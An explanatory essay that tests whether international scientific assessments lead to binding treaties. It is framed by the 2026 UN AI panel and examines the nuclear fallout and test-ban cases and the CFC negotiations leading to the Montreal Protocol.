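# Do international scientific assessments lead to binding regulation?

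## The claim that science comes first, and how to test it

An international scientific assessment is a review of existing research that experts prepare for governments, usually on a problem that no country can deal with alone. The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body founded in 1988. Other bodies assess atomic radiation, biodiversity and, since 2026, artificial intelligence (AI). Only states can make rules in response, which they do mainly by making treaties. Some treaties ban particular activities, such as testing nuclear weapons in the air or making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

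People who want international rules for a new danger often propose setting up a scientific panel first. Their proposal rests on the science-first claim, which is that scientific consensus comes before binding regulation and brings it about. If the claim is true, a panel on AI is a sensible first step towards an international AI regulator. Otherwise, the panel may still be worth having for other reasons, or it may give governments something to do instead of regulating.

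### The claim as its supporters make it

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made the claim that science comes first several times in 2026, as the UN's new panel of 40 experts on AI began its work. "We need shared understandings to build effective guardrails," he said in early February (UN News, 2026). Later that month he told an audience in New Delhi that "policy cannot be built on guesswork" (UN News, *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development*, 2026). When the panel's preliminary report came out in July, UN News quoted him as saying: "The science is here." His message to governments was now "do not wait".

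A more careful version comes from Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. They call shared scientific understanding "a necessary precondition for progress" on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, and add that it does not guarantee cooperation. The caveat tends to get lost. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, repeat the line about a precondition in their review of proposed AI treaties, but without the warning attached. (Their own proposal is less patient than the line suggests: they want a treaty that starts with the measures already available and adapts as research comes in.)

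The claim that scientific consensus is necessary for binding regulation needs different evidence from the claim that consensus causes it. One binding treaty that states concluded before the scientists agreed would be enough to refute the claim of necessity. It is harder to refute the causal claim, since a supporter can always reply that the science needed more time to have an effect. Pouget and colleagues themselves describe a case that is awkward for the causal claim. The Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research has produced robust findings on climate change in Antarctica, yet states have been negotiating over marine protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002.

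### The linear model and the objection to it

The science-first claim is based on what scholars of science and policy call the linear model. Grundmann, in *The role of expertise in governance processes*, traces it to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who wrote *Science, the Endless Frontier* for the US government in 1945. In this model, researchers first produce basic knowledge without considering its use. Others then adapt that knowledge to particular problems, and finally engineers, businesses and politicians put it into practice. The model makes large assumptions: that the knowledge is unambiguous, that people can apply it more or less directly, and that decision makers will change course when they learn something new. If they do not, believers in the model look for a barrier to remove, such as ignorance or vested interests.

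Applied to treaties, the model implies that less uncertainty means more agreement. Grundmann quotes Al Gore, the former US vice president, as saying that "more research and better research and better targeted research is absolutely essential" to build the political consensus for action on climate. But if proof has to come first, anyone who dislikes a proposed rule can ask for more research, and Grundmann shows opponents of controls doing this over both ozone and climate. openDemocracy's *Two faces of denial* reports that Roger Pielke Jr., one of the model's best-known critics, still thinks it entirely appropriate where people share values and uncertainty is low. International regulation rarely meets both conditions.

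The main objection is that political goals also decide which science governments ask for. Pielke and Betsill (1997), in *Policy for science for policy*, describe a loop in which a society sets a goal and derives research questions from it, and politicians may then revise the goal in light of the answers. Their chief example is US ozone policy. In 1977, well before the evidence was complete, Congress settled how much evidence would oblige the government to regulate. They contrast this with acid rain. In 1980 Congress created a ten-year research programme to examine causes, effects and possible responses, but a new director moved it away from policy and economics and towards natural science. The programme produced a great deal of respectable research but very little on the questions legislators needed answered when they came to decide, such as how the timing of controls would affect the economy.

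The choice of question can also change the answer. In 2001 the European Environment Agency described an assessment of what it would cost to reduce acidification in Europe. The cost looked much higher when the assessors left out the side benefit of slowing climate change by burning less fossil fuel. Both figures could be sound, but a decision about scope, which involved values, determined which one reached a minister.

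Some sociologists of science go further and argue that scientific claims and political order produce each other, so that nobody can separate them even in principle. The question here requires only the more modest objection that the people who wanted the panel and chose its questions may already have wanted the treaty. The findings can still surprise those people and change what they do, but an account of the assessment's influence has to begin before the panel reports.

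### What counts as an assessment

*Definitions and analytical framework*, by a group of experts who reviewed marine assessments for the UN, follows Mitchell and colleagues (2006) in defining assessments as formal efforts to assemble selected knowledge and make it public in a form useful for decisions. "Formal" means that one can identify the participants, products and issuing authority. "Selected" means that the work has a defined scope.

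For a compound that may harm fish, a chemist does research by measuring how fast it breaks down in water. A panel makes an assessment by comparing forty such measurements and stating a likely range and how confident it is. An academy of sciences gives advice when it tells ministers to ban the compound, and regulation begins when a law or treaty forbids its sale. These categories can overlap. The marine experts accepted that an assessment may include research done specifically for it, and the specialists convened by the European Environment Agency could not agree on whether assessments should recommend action. Most international panels aim to be "policy-relevant" but "policy-neutral", which means they describe the consequences of various choices and leave the decision to governments.

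An assessment body is a standing group of experts that reviews existing research for governments but does not make rules. These bodies differ in how much control governments have over the text. As Pouget and colleagues explain, delegates from 195 states approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. States also approve the summaries of the biodiversity panel, IPBES, usually in less detail. Governments can supply data to the UN committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, and comment on its drafts, but they do not approve the result.

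Experts can carry out an assessment well and still change nothing. The marine experts held that an assessment has influence only if its users find it relevant to their decisions, fair in its procedure and scientifically credible. These qualities can conflict, since adding participants to make the process fairer may bring in people who know less. According to the National Academies' *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007), an assessment can break a political deadlock over a scientific question only if the science allows a clear answer and some policy-making body already has the issue on its agenda. The second condition poses a problem for the science-first claim, because it requires some of the politics to come before the science.

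### What makes a rule binding

A treaty is a written agreement, governed by international law, by which states or international organisations intend to create legal rights and duties. The intention matters more than the document's title. States often call a document a "declaration" to signal that they are only stating aspirations, but the UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* lists the 1984 declaration by Britain and China on Hong Kong as a treaty. Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires its parties to perform it in good faith.

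Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, distinguishes whether a rule is binding from whether it is enforceable, whether it is precise, and whether a court can apply it. A duty can be binding even if it is vague and has no court or penalty behind it, and a non-binding pledge can be exact. A duty is legal if officials regard compliance as required. Not every sentence of a treaty creates a duty. "Shall" usually does and "should" usually does not, which is why the last issue that negotiators settled in Paris in 2015 was a "shall" that had entered the text by mistake. The 1992 climate convention was a treaty, but its drafters worded the emissions target for rich countries as an aim.

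The word "treaty" is therefore too broad for testing the science-first claim. The better unit is a binding regime, which is a treaty and its institutions that place specific legal duties on states, such as a limit on production or emissions. By that standard, the 1992 convention did not regulate emissions.

An international regulator is a body that can set standards, verify compliance or trigger consequences, not just report. A binding regime can exist with only a weak regulator, or none, and Bodansky notes that many international agreements, perhaps most, provide little enforcement. Proposals for AI tend to ask for both a binding regime and a regulator. Scholefield and colleagues describe one plan for an international organisation that would monitor and enforce a treaty, and another for a body that would certify whether states meet international standards. Under the second plan, certified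 states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

Many environmental regimes begin with a framework convention, which sets aims and procedures and leaves specific limits to later agreements. A protocol is a later treaty under the convention that adds specific duties, and states must sign and ratify it separately, according to InforMEA, the UN's treaty glossary. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited ozone-destroying chemicals, followed the Vienna Convention of 1985. This arrangement lets states agree on something while the details remain in dispute. But if a scientific panel reports between the two treaties, a writer can make it look late by comparing it with the convention, or early by comparing it with the protocol.

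### Four ways a panel and a regime can be related

The panel may come first and cause the rules, as the science-first claim predicts. Or the rules may come first, with states agreeing on limits and then writing a panel into the treaty because they need experts to tell them whether the limits are working. The two may also develop together, as reports prompt tighter limits, which raise new questions for the experts. Finally, the panel may delay or replace the rules, because appointing experts eases the pressure on governments to act, and negotiations then begin late or not at all.

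Acceleration means that a panel makes binding rules come sooner, or be stricter, than they otherwise would. Substitution means that a panel relieves the pressure for binding rules and so delays or replaces them. The same panel may do both at different times. It may also make no difference, a possibility that deserves more attention than it gets.

It is easier to suspect than to prove that a non-binding body took the place of a treaty, as the case of forests shows. Industrialised countries tried and failed to open negotiations on a global forest convention. Talks in an Intergovernmental Panel on Forests led instead, in 2000, to a UN forum with no power to bind anyone. Grundmann, drawing on the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov, also reports that developing countries jointly opposed the convention, and that Brazil's negotiator regarded forests as national resources and not as a global commons.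 Given that opposition, there might have been no treaty even without the forum.

### Three tests

An assessment programme that comes before a law did not necessarily lead to it. Congress founded the acid rain programme in 1980 and passed major new air pollution law in 1990, but Pielke and Betsill found that the programme's first assessment came out two years late, the second and third never appeared, and the final one came too late for the debate over the law. A panel may also precede a treaty because one public scare produced both, or because governments that had already decided to negotiate set up the panel to prepare for the talks.

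People who agree that a panel mattered can still disagree about how much. On its archived website, the IPCC credits its 1990 report with a "decisive role" in creating the climate convention. SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment organisation, states in a factsheet only that the report "played a role" in setting up the negotiations. Three tests help to narrow such disagreements.

The first test is the order of events, because it is easy to check. A finding cannot have caused a decision that people had already made, so the order of events can refute a causal claim, though it cannot confirm one. Pielke and Betsill used this test against an earlier history of US ozone policy, which credited the discovery of the ozone hole with reviving the government's interest. They attribute the revival to a lawsuit that was already in court six months before the discovery was published. The dates to collect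 are those of the panel's founding, its first report, the decision to negotiate, the convention and the protocol.

The next test is whether a finding can be traced to a clause in the treaty. The best evidence is a number, a list of substances or a deadline that appears in an assessment, then in a negotiator's draft, then in the treaty. A citation alone is weaker evidence because, as Grundmann points out, politicians like to present contested decisions as the verdict of science. A preamble may cite a panel many times even if the panel had little influence on the treaty's terms. The test can also miss real influence, since an assessment may change what officials believe or want without changing any text. The marine experts also warned that an assessment's full effects may take a long time to emerge.

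The last test is to estimate what would probably have happened without the panel. It matters most, but its result is the least certain because nobody can observe the answer. Relevant evidence includes what states had already promised, what the affected industries wanted, and how a similar problem fared without a panel. The result is a judgement of likelihood. Pielke and Betsill, for example, write that it is uncertain what would have happened without the legal mandate of 1977, though "plausible" that the US government would have continued to resist international talks.

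An invented example illustrates all three. Suppose shipowners paint their hulls with a compound called brenol, which turns up in seabird eggs. Governments appoint a panel in 2001. In 2004 the panel reports that eggs stop hatching where the water contains more than 3 nanograms of brenol per litre, and in 2007 forty states sign a protocol that bans brenol paint from 2012. This order of events fits the claim that science comes first.

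A historian then finds in the negotiating files that the wording of the ban and the 2012 deadline both come from a law that the country with the largest ports passed in 1999, two years before the panel existed. The panel's figure of 3 nanograms appears once, in an annex that exempts ships in waters below that level, so the clause that can be traced to the panel weakens the ban. The files also show that the two biggest paint makers already sold a substitute and were lobbying for a worldwide ban so that cheaper rivals would have to switch too. A neighbouring group of states, with no panel, had adopted the same ban in 2006. Without the panel, the protocol would probably have come at about the same time, and it would have been slightly stricter.

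## Radioactive fallout and the nuclear test ban, 1955 to 1996

Nuclear fallout is the earliest case, and its support for the science-first claim may be weaker than it first appears. In December 1955 the UN General Assembly created the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which published assessments in 1958 and 1962. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The UN Information Service, in *United Nations Scientific Body still Tracks Radiation 50 Years on* (2006), credits the two reports with laying the scientific grounds for the treaty. An official quoted by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called UNSCEAR's early reports the treaty's "scientific foundation". Historians of UNSCEAR are more sceptical, partly because of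 how the committee began.

### A committee in place of a ban?

Fallout is the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air, some of which drifts around the world before it settles. The US military studied it in secret until March 1954, when a miscalculated hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands, Castle Bravo, contaminated nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Néstor Herran, in a chapter of *Living in a Nuclear World*, edited by Bensaude-Vincent, Boudia and Sato, reports that petitions in Japan for a ban on nuclear weapons gathered more than 35 million signatures. In April 1954 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, asked for a "standstill agreement" on testing. The demand for a rule therefore came about twenty months before the panel was created.

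Supporters of a panel had quite different aims. In 1955 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a UN commission that would agree on a danger threshold for radiation and recommend how to stay below it. This commission would have come close to regulating nuclear tests. The US government wanted something weaker. In June 1955 it proposed that the UN pool the world's knowledge of radiation and health. That month President Eisenhower also approved advice that a moratorium on hydrogen bomb tests was against US interests unless it was part of a comprehensive disarmament agreement with safeguards.

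According to Higuchi's *Political Fallout*, the United States and Britain sponsored the committee as a purely technical body to keep fallout separate from the question of a test ban. When a British minister backed the American plan in July 1955, the MP Arthur Henderson asked whether the investigation would not be more effective if tests stopped (Hansard, 1955). Poland's delegate argued that research was worthwhile but not enough, and that a first stage might be an agreement to end testing, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 777th Meeting* (1955). Australia's delegate saw "apparently no cause for alarm" and thought a hundred years might pass before anyone could assess the genetic effects. A United Nations list of test-ban proposals includes a Soviet amendment that called on the nuclear powers to keep working towards an end to tests. The Assembly created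 the committee without adopting that amendment.

Fallout is the first documented case for substitution. Herran cites three other historians, Boudia, Hamblin and Higuchi, on UNSCEAR's role in delaying a test ban. The evidence that delay was a motive is good, but the evidence that the committee caused a delay is weaker. Eisenhower had ruled out a separate moratorium before the committee existed, so there may have been no early treaty for it to delay. The committee also had support beyond the opponents of a ban. Poland supported it, and India asked for a wider membership.

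### What UNSCEAR found and would not recommend

Fifteen states, including the three that then had nuclear weapons, sent representatives to the committee. It depended heavily on its sponsors for data. Its 1958 report contained the first world map of strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that bones absorb because it is chemically similar to calcium. The map used data from 350 stations, most of which, Herran notes, belonged to an existing American network.

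Higuchi describes how Britain and the United States used these resources to steer the committee towards a reassuring conclusion, but they lost their lead. Researchers in Japan discovered highly contaminated rice, and Soviet physicists and geneticists challenged the Western view of the risks. In May 1958 Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to the UN, who had put forward the American plan three years earlier, warned Washington in a secret cable (Office of the Historian, *Telegram 1310 From USUN*) that the report would "increase pressures for test suspension".

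Lodge passed on the draft's estimates that, on the most pessimistic assumptions, continued testing could cause 2,000 to 30,000 cases of leukaemia a year, 6,000 to 170,000 bone tumours and 1,000 to 120,000 major genetic defects. The top estimate for genetic defects was 120 times the bottom one, so there was little consensus on the size of the harm. The draft also showed that the health hazard from tests was only a fraction of that from medical and natural radiation. Lodge admitted that few of the facts were new and that many came from a report by the US National Academy of Sciences, but he worried that the "UN imprint" would bring the findings worldwide attention and authority.

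Governments do not approve UNSCEAR's reports, but they bargained over the wording of the 1958 report. The State Department had accepted a Belgian draft of the key paragraph as the best it could get. In the final report, the committee listed several steps that would benefit human health, including ending contamination by nuclear explosions and avoiding unnecessary medical exposure. It added that decisions about controlling these sources lay outside its work. The committee went further in 1962, when both superpowers were testing again. It found no effective way to prevent the harm from worldwide fallout and concluded that a final end to tests would benefit present and future generations. It still did not set a safe limit or propose a treaty.

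Lodge advised that if the United States was going to favour suspending tests, it should say so before the report appeared. The report came out on 10 August 1958, and on 22 August Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year from the end of October. The Soviet Union had announced its own halt in March. Higuchi argues that the new understanding of fallout influenced the decisions that led to the moratorium. If so, the committee behind the report helped to bring about a temporary test ban, even though two governments had sponsored it to keep a ban off the agenda. However, another group of experts, which had studied whether secret tests could be detected, finished its work the day before Eisenhower's offer.

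### Why the 1963 treaty was partial

Fallout science and public protest are hard to separate because each influenced the other. In June 1956, committees of the US National Academy of Sciences and the British Medical Research Council published separate assessments. Both were reassuring about genetic damage, but they disagreed strongly about the cancer risk from strontium-90. According to Higuchi, that disagreement firmly linked fallout to the test-ban debate, because campaigners began to demand a halt to tests as a precaution. This doesn't fit the linear model well, since disagreement among experts added to the pressure on governments.

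Protesters also collected evidence. A citizens' committee in St Louis measured strontium-90 in children's teeth. Local surveys in the United States and Britain between 1958 and 1960 found unusually contaminated wheat and milk, and officials had to admit that their assurances of safety lacked a sufficient scientific basis. UNSCEAR contributed to this debate but was not its most prominent participant.

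The superpowers' interests shaped what they were willing to give up. In September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, the first underground nuclear explosion to contain its radioactive products fully. A state could now keep testing without spreading fallout. In May 1958 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that it might be possible to promise that future tests would produce no fallout, according to a memorandum of their conversation published by the Office of the Historian. The 1963 treaty was a similar compromise, since it left underground testing legal.

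Historians have usually read the treaty as a step in arms control, and Békés (2018) credits it to cooperation between the superpowers. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 fits that reading. It gave the American and Soviet leaders a reason to show that they could agree on something, which may help to explain why Nikita Khrushchev accepted a partial ban in July 1963. But the idea of a partial ban predates the crisis. Eisenhower had offered to ban atmospheric tests alone in April 1959, and the American and British governments repeated the offer in September 1961 and August 1962. The Soviet Union refused each time. The form of the offer owed more to the loss of public trust over fallout and to the new technique of underground testing, the two factors that Higuchi emphasises.

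The treaty's text partly supports this. The preamble states the aim of ending "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances", and Article I forbids even an underground explosion if it spreads debris beyond the testing state's borders. Negotiators concerned only with the arms race would have had little reason to write that clause. However, the treaty does not mention UNSCEAR and contains no figure from its reports.

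Without UNSCEAR, a similar treaty would probably have been signed at about the same time. National scientific bodies, local surveys and the protest movement would still have made fallout a political problem, and the Soviet change of mind would still have determined the date. The committee probably mattered most in 1958, when its authority made the American position harder to maintain.

The partial ban dealt with the harm the scientists had assessed, but it also took away much of the pressure for a complete ban, which supporters worried about fallout may not have intended. Public concern about fallout faded after tests moved underground, where, as Higuchi points out, the public could no longer see the health and environmental costs of the arms race.

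### Whether anyone could check

A complete ban had stalled on a different scientific question, whether states could detect violations. Scientists from the two blocs studied this question at the Conference of Experts, which met in Geneva from 1 July 1958. They did not have to decide whether tests were harmful. *The GSE Story* (Console 2025), a history by an Italian seismologist who took part in later work on the problem, reports that they concluded that sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris would readily reveal tests on the surface or in the air, and that underwater sensors would detect tests in the ocean. For an explosion deep underground, the only evidence at a distance was the seismic wave, which can look like that of an earthquake.

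The proposed network would have 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismic sensors. It would correctly identify 90 per cent of earthquakes whose seismic signals were as strong as those of a 5-kiloton explosion, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 10 per cent. Soviet scientists expected about 20 such cases a year, and American scientists about 100.

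This apparent agreement soon broke down. The United States fired more underground shots that autumn, and in January 1959 its delegates told the test-ban negotiators in Geneva that the seismic signals were weaker than the experts had assumed, so many more earthquakes could be mistaken for bombs. A state might also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. The Soviet side objected to reopening a settled report. By early 1963 the dispute had narrowed to the number of inspections a year. The Soviet Union offered three and the United States asked for seven, and they never agreed. The treaty covered the environments where states thought they could manage without inspectors.

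The technical doubts were real, but people could also exploit them. The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that seismometers had detected Rainier no more than 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, it revised the distance to 3,700 kilometres, based on a doubtful recording in Alaska. Nobody built the 1958 network, but Console reports that, judging by how later networks performed, it would have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3 instead of magnitude 4, which means ground motion ten times smaller.

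### Building the means of checking

Seismologists continued to meet in Geneva but achieved little. After a meeting in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would achieve nothing and that experts needed a continuous process with a clear political mandate. On 22 July 1976, the UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts. The group was to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the links to carry their data, and the centres that would use the data to locate and identify events.

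The group did not stop at a design. Its members tried the system out, mostly on natural earthquakes, in three worldwide tests:

| Test | What the group tried |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Stations sent short summaries of each signal, mainly over the world's weather-data network |
| 1991 | Stations also sent full recordings over high-speed links to four experimental data centres |
| 1995 to 2000 | A prototype international data centre in Arlington, Virginia, ran continuously, and over 50 countries took part |

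The Arlington centre catalogued 99,212 seismic events, and its operators later passed their software to the permanent centre in Vienna. Expert work is much easier to link to treaty text here than in UNSCEAR's case. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, includes the seismic network that the group developed, and negotiators modelled the treaty's three other monitoring networks on that network.

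But the group did not start the negotiations, which opened only in 1994, eighteen years after it began work and after the Cold War had ended. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty, says that the group kept the idea of a ban alive when political will was lacking, and showed that seismic verification was feasible. Long technical studies may also have suited governments that did not want to negotiate, and the dates alone cannot settle the matter. Once governments wanted a treaty, they had a tested system to adopt and finished negotiating in less than three years. The group's work therefore probably sped up the end of the process, even if it did not speed up the start.

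UNSCEAR and the seismologists helped in different ways because they answered different questions. An estimate of leukaemia cases can strengthen the demand for a rule, but a government cannot use it to judge whether a rival will cheat. For that it needs a monitoring system, whose designers need at least the outline of a rule before they can begin, because they must know what counts as a violation. Neither group could settle the political questions of how much risk people should accept and how many undetected small explosions a government should tolerate. The seismologists could, however, test part of their design by running the network, while many of the cancers and genetic defects that UNSCEAR estimated would appear only after years or generations.

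Good verification has not been enough to bring the 1996 treaty into force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States, have not ratified, so the ban is not yet binding. In June 2026 the CTBTO (2026) still described its task as getting the monitoring system ready for the day the treaty takes effect. The system already monitors for nuclear tests, and it works well enough that a station in Japan detected radioactive material from the Fukushima nuclear accident within a day in March 2011.

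## Regulating CFCs before the science was settled, 1974 to 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals once used in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foams, and to clean electronic circuits. In the upper atmosphere they destroy ozone, a gas that shields life on the ground from harmful ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 limited their production and use, and many people regard it as the most successful environmental treaty.

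In the usual account of the Montreal Protocol, scientists became certain, the public demanded action, governments negotiated, and industry then invented substitutes. *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, a Dialogue Earth article for the treaty's 25th anniversary, sets out this account and argues that the historical record supports none of its steps well. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that scientists were indispensable to the treaty, but also that the case for controls "rested on unproven scientific theories". Both statements hold up, so ozone is harder to fit to the claim that settled science comes before regulation than supporters or critics of that claim tend to allow.

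### How a chlorine atom destroys ozone

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* on what happens to CFCs in the atmosphere. CFCs last a long time because of the same properties that made them useful. They do not burn, react with almost nothing and barely dissolve in water, so neither chemical reactions nor rain removes them from the lower atmosphere. Molina and Rowland calculated that the two most common ones, CFC-11 and CFC-12, would stay in the air for 40 to 150 years and in that time drift up into the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the world's ozone.

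At heights of 20 to 40 kilometres, ultraviolet light is intense enough to split CFC molecules and free their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), which leaves ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). When the chlorine monoxide meets a single oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair off and the chlorine is free again:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

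The reaction leaves the chlorine unchanged, so it can attack another ozone molecule. According to Columbia University teaching material, each chlorine atom breaks down about 10,000 ozone molecules. The chain usually stops when the chlorine reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, some of which sinks into the lower atmosphere and washes out in the rain.

Molina and Rowland predicted ozone loss from laboratory measurements and calculations before anyone had observed it. They also explained why waiting for observations would be risky. Because CFCs take years to rise into the stratosphere, any loss that scientists detected would keep growing for some time, even if governments cut emissions at once. Less ozone would mean more ultraviolet light at ground level and more skin cancer. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported a 1982 estimate by the US National Academy of Sciences that each 1 per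 cent loss of ozone would cause 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases.

### National bans and changing estimates

The US Congress held its first hearing on CFCs in December 1974, six months after the paper. In 1975 a White House task force concluded that CFC releases were a legitimate cause for concern, and recommended restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences agreed. As Pielke and Betsill recount, a US ban on CFCs in "nonessential" aerosols, meaning those for which a substitute existed, took effect in December 1978. Sweden, Norway and Canada adopted similar bans around the same time. The European Community waited until 1980 to require even a 30 per cent cut in CFC use in aerosols from 1976 levels, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay that relies on Benedick's own history.

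These national bans on CFCs in spray cans were binding. Governments would have had no reason to adopt them without Molina and Rowland's theory, but they acted before anyone had confirmed it in the atmosphere and before scientists had reached a consensus. The bans also dealt with the easiest part of the problem, because spray cans could use other propellants, while refrigerators and circuit-board factories had no ready alternative to CFCs.

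Over the next few years the Academy repeatedly revised its estimate of how much ozone would eventually disappear if CFC emissions continued:

| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5 per cent |
| 1979 | 16.5 per cent |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 per cent |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 per cent |

Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported that the 1979 panel expected half of the predicted ozone loss to occur within 30 years. A British government report questioned whether such estimates meant much when the stratosphere was so poorly understood. This doubt was reasonable, since new chemical findings had reduced the calculated loss from about 10 per cent to about 6 per cent in a single year, according to a 1981 paper for the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

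Policy did not follow these numbers. In October 1980, after the highest estimate, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to freeze CFC production. Ronald Reagan won the presidency a month later, and the agency's new head did not pursue the proposal. In late 1986, when the Academy's latest estimate was the lowest of the four, the US government called for cuts of up to 95 per cent. One reason is that the government had started to worry about growth in CFC use, which by 1987 the EPA expected to average 2.5 per cent a year without controls.

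US law was another reason. In 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require regulation of any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and so endanger public health. Estimates of either 3 or 16 per cent could meet that test. The law also required the EPA to report to Congress on ozone every two years, which led to the Academy's 1982 report, the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction*. Two members of Congress who wanted to remove the duty to regulate found the report's lower estimate helpful, but a group led by Senator Robert Stafford stopped them.

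International assessments also began early. UNEP's committee of experts on the ozone layer produced an assessment of ozone depletion and its effects at its third session, in Paris in November 1979, but states did not agree on binding limits until almost eight years later. Regular international review of the science was therefore not enough to produce a treaty quickly.

### The Vienna Convention and the ozone hole

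UNEP set up a working group in 1981 to draft a treaty. In March 1985, delegates from 43 countries completed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Under this framework convention, the parties would cooperate on research and exchange information about CFCs, but it set no limits on them. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes that a resolution passed in Vienna gave UNEP the power to start talks on a protocol. When those talks opened in December 1986, the US delegate praised the convention but regretted that governments had been unable to agree on controls at the same time, according to UNEP's record of the session.

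In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, three British scientists reported in *Nature* that ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40 per cent lower each spring than in the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Syowa, a Japanese station in Antarctica, had recorded unusually low ozone in October 1982, but according to a World Meteorological Organization chronology, nobody recognised the significance until the following year. Benedick says that the British team hesitated to publish a result so hard to believe, and that the computers handling satellite data had been rejecting readings that low as errors.

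Governments had already decided in March to negotiate, before the ozone hole was discovered. The discovery therefore cannot explain that decision, although EARTH Magazine writes that world leaders "sprang into action" after it. The discovery may still have made them hurry. Peter Usher, a UNEP official, told Pielke and Betsill that the talks before Montreal were more intense and urgent than those before Vienna.

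### The 1986 assessment and the meeting in Würzburg

The main international assessment available to the negotiators began in 1984, before the Vienna conference. NASA and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration launched it with the WMO, UNEP, the US aviation authority, the West German research ministry and the European Commission. About 150 scientists of various nationalities worked on it for more than a year under American leadership. Their report, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, came out in early 1986 in three volumes totalling nearly 1,100 pages. The sponsors had assembled the group only for this report. Although the European Community was the main opponent of controls, its own Commission had co-sponsored the assessment.

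Benedick calls a shared body of data and analysis "the prerequisite for a political solution", but he acknowledges that the data proved little. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. At existing emissions, the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years. The few available measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease.

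Governments continued to argue about the forecasts after the assessment. At the second round of protocol talks, in Vienna in February 1987, the US delegation presented an EPA analysis based on a single simplified model. Other delegations could not judge its reliability because nobody had run the same scenarios through other models. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, later said that European and American delegates had gone home with quite different predictions. He feared that governments would use the scientific debate as an excuse to do nothing, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987).

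UNEP therefore brought seven scientists from Belgium, Norway, Britain and the United States to Würzburg, in West Germany, on 9 and 10 April. They compared five models on the same nine scenarios, which varied the chemicals covered, the size of the cut and the share of countries that would comply. The first scenario was a freeze on CFC-11 and CFC-12 alone, covering 80 per cent of use in developed countries, and the calculated ozone loss by 2050 was 6.1 to 10.2 per cent. With a true worldwide freeze on the main CFCs and halons, the calculated loss stayed below 2 per cent. Halons are related chemicals, used in fire extinguishers, that contain bromine, which also destroys ozone.

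The choice of policy therefore affected the forecast more than the choice of model did. But UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments* (1987) warned that the models could agree and all be wrong, because they treated atmospheric chemistry in similar ways and could share the same mistake. Nobody had adequately checked any of them against the real atmosphere.

Tolba presented the result more boldly. At the third round of talks, in Geneva at the end of April, he told delegates that nobody could still oppose regulation by citing scientific disagreement. He wanted a strict treaty, and proposed in the same speech that CFC production end by 2000. He was right that the dispute between the European and American models was over, but the scientists had not shown that the models were correct.

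Governments responded differently to the Würzburg results. The European Community announced that it had re-examined its position since February and would now accept a freeze followed by an automatic cut of 20 per cent. It credited the change to a draft text by the chairman of the talks and did not mention Würzburg. Japan complained that nobody had invited it to the meeting, and wanted its own expert to study the report. The West German delegate conceded that scientists had not established a strict causal link between CFC emissions and harm to health, but argued that by the time they did, it would probably be too late to act.

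The science most visibly affected the list of chemicals. The Würzburg group found that limiting only CFC-11 and CFC-12 would still allow significant growth in atmospheric chlorine, because the use of CFC-113, a solvent, was rising fast. By the end of the Geneva session, Tolba reported a general consensus on freezing CFC-113 as well, though the Community still insisted that its own offer covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12.

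### What the Protocol required

States signed the Protocol in Montreal on 16 September 1987. Its original terms were much weaker than the later ones:

| Subject | Original terms |
|---|---|
| Five CFCs | A freeze at 1986 levels from mid-1989, a 20 per cent cut from mid-1993 and a 50 per cent cut from mid-1998 |
| Three halons | A freeze at 1986 levels from 1992 |
| Trade | A ban on importing these chemicals from states outside the treaty, within a year of its entry into force |
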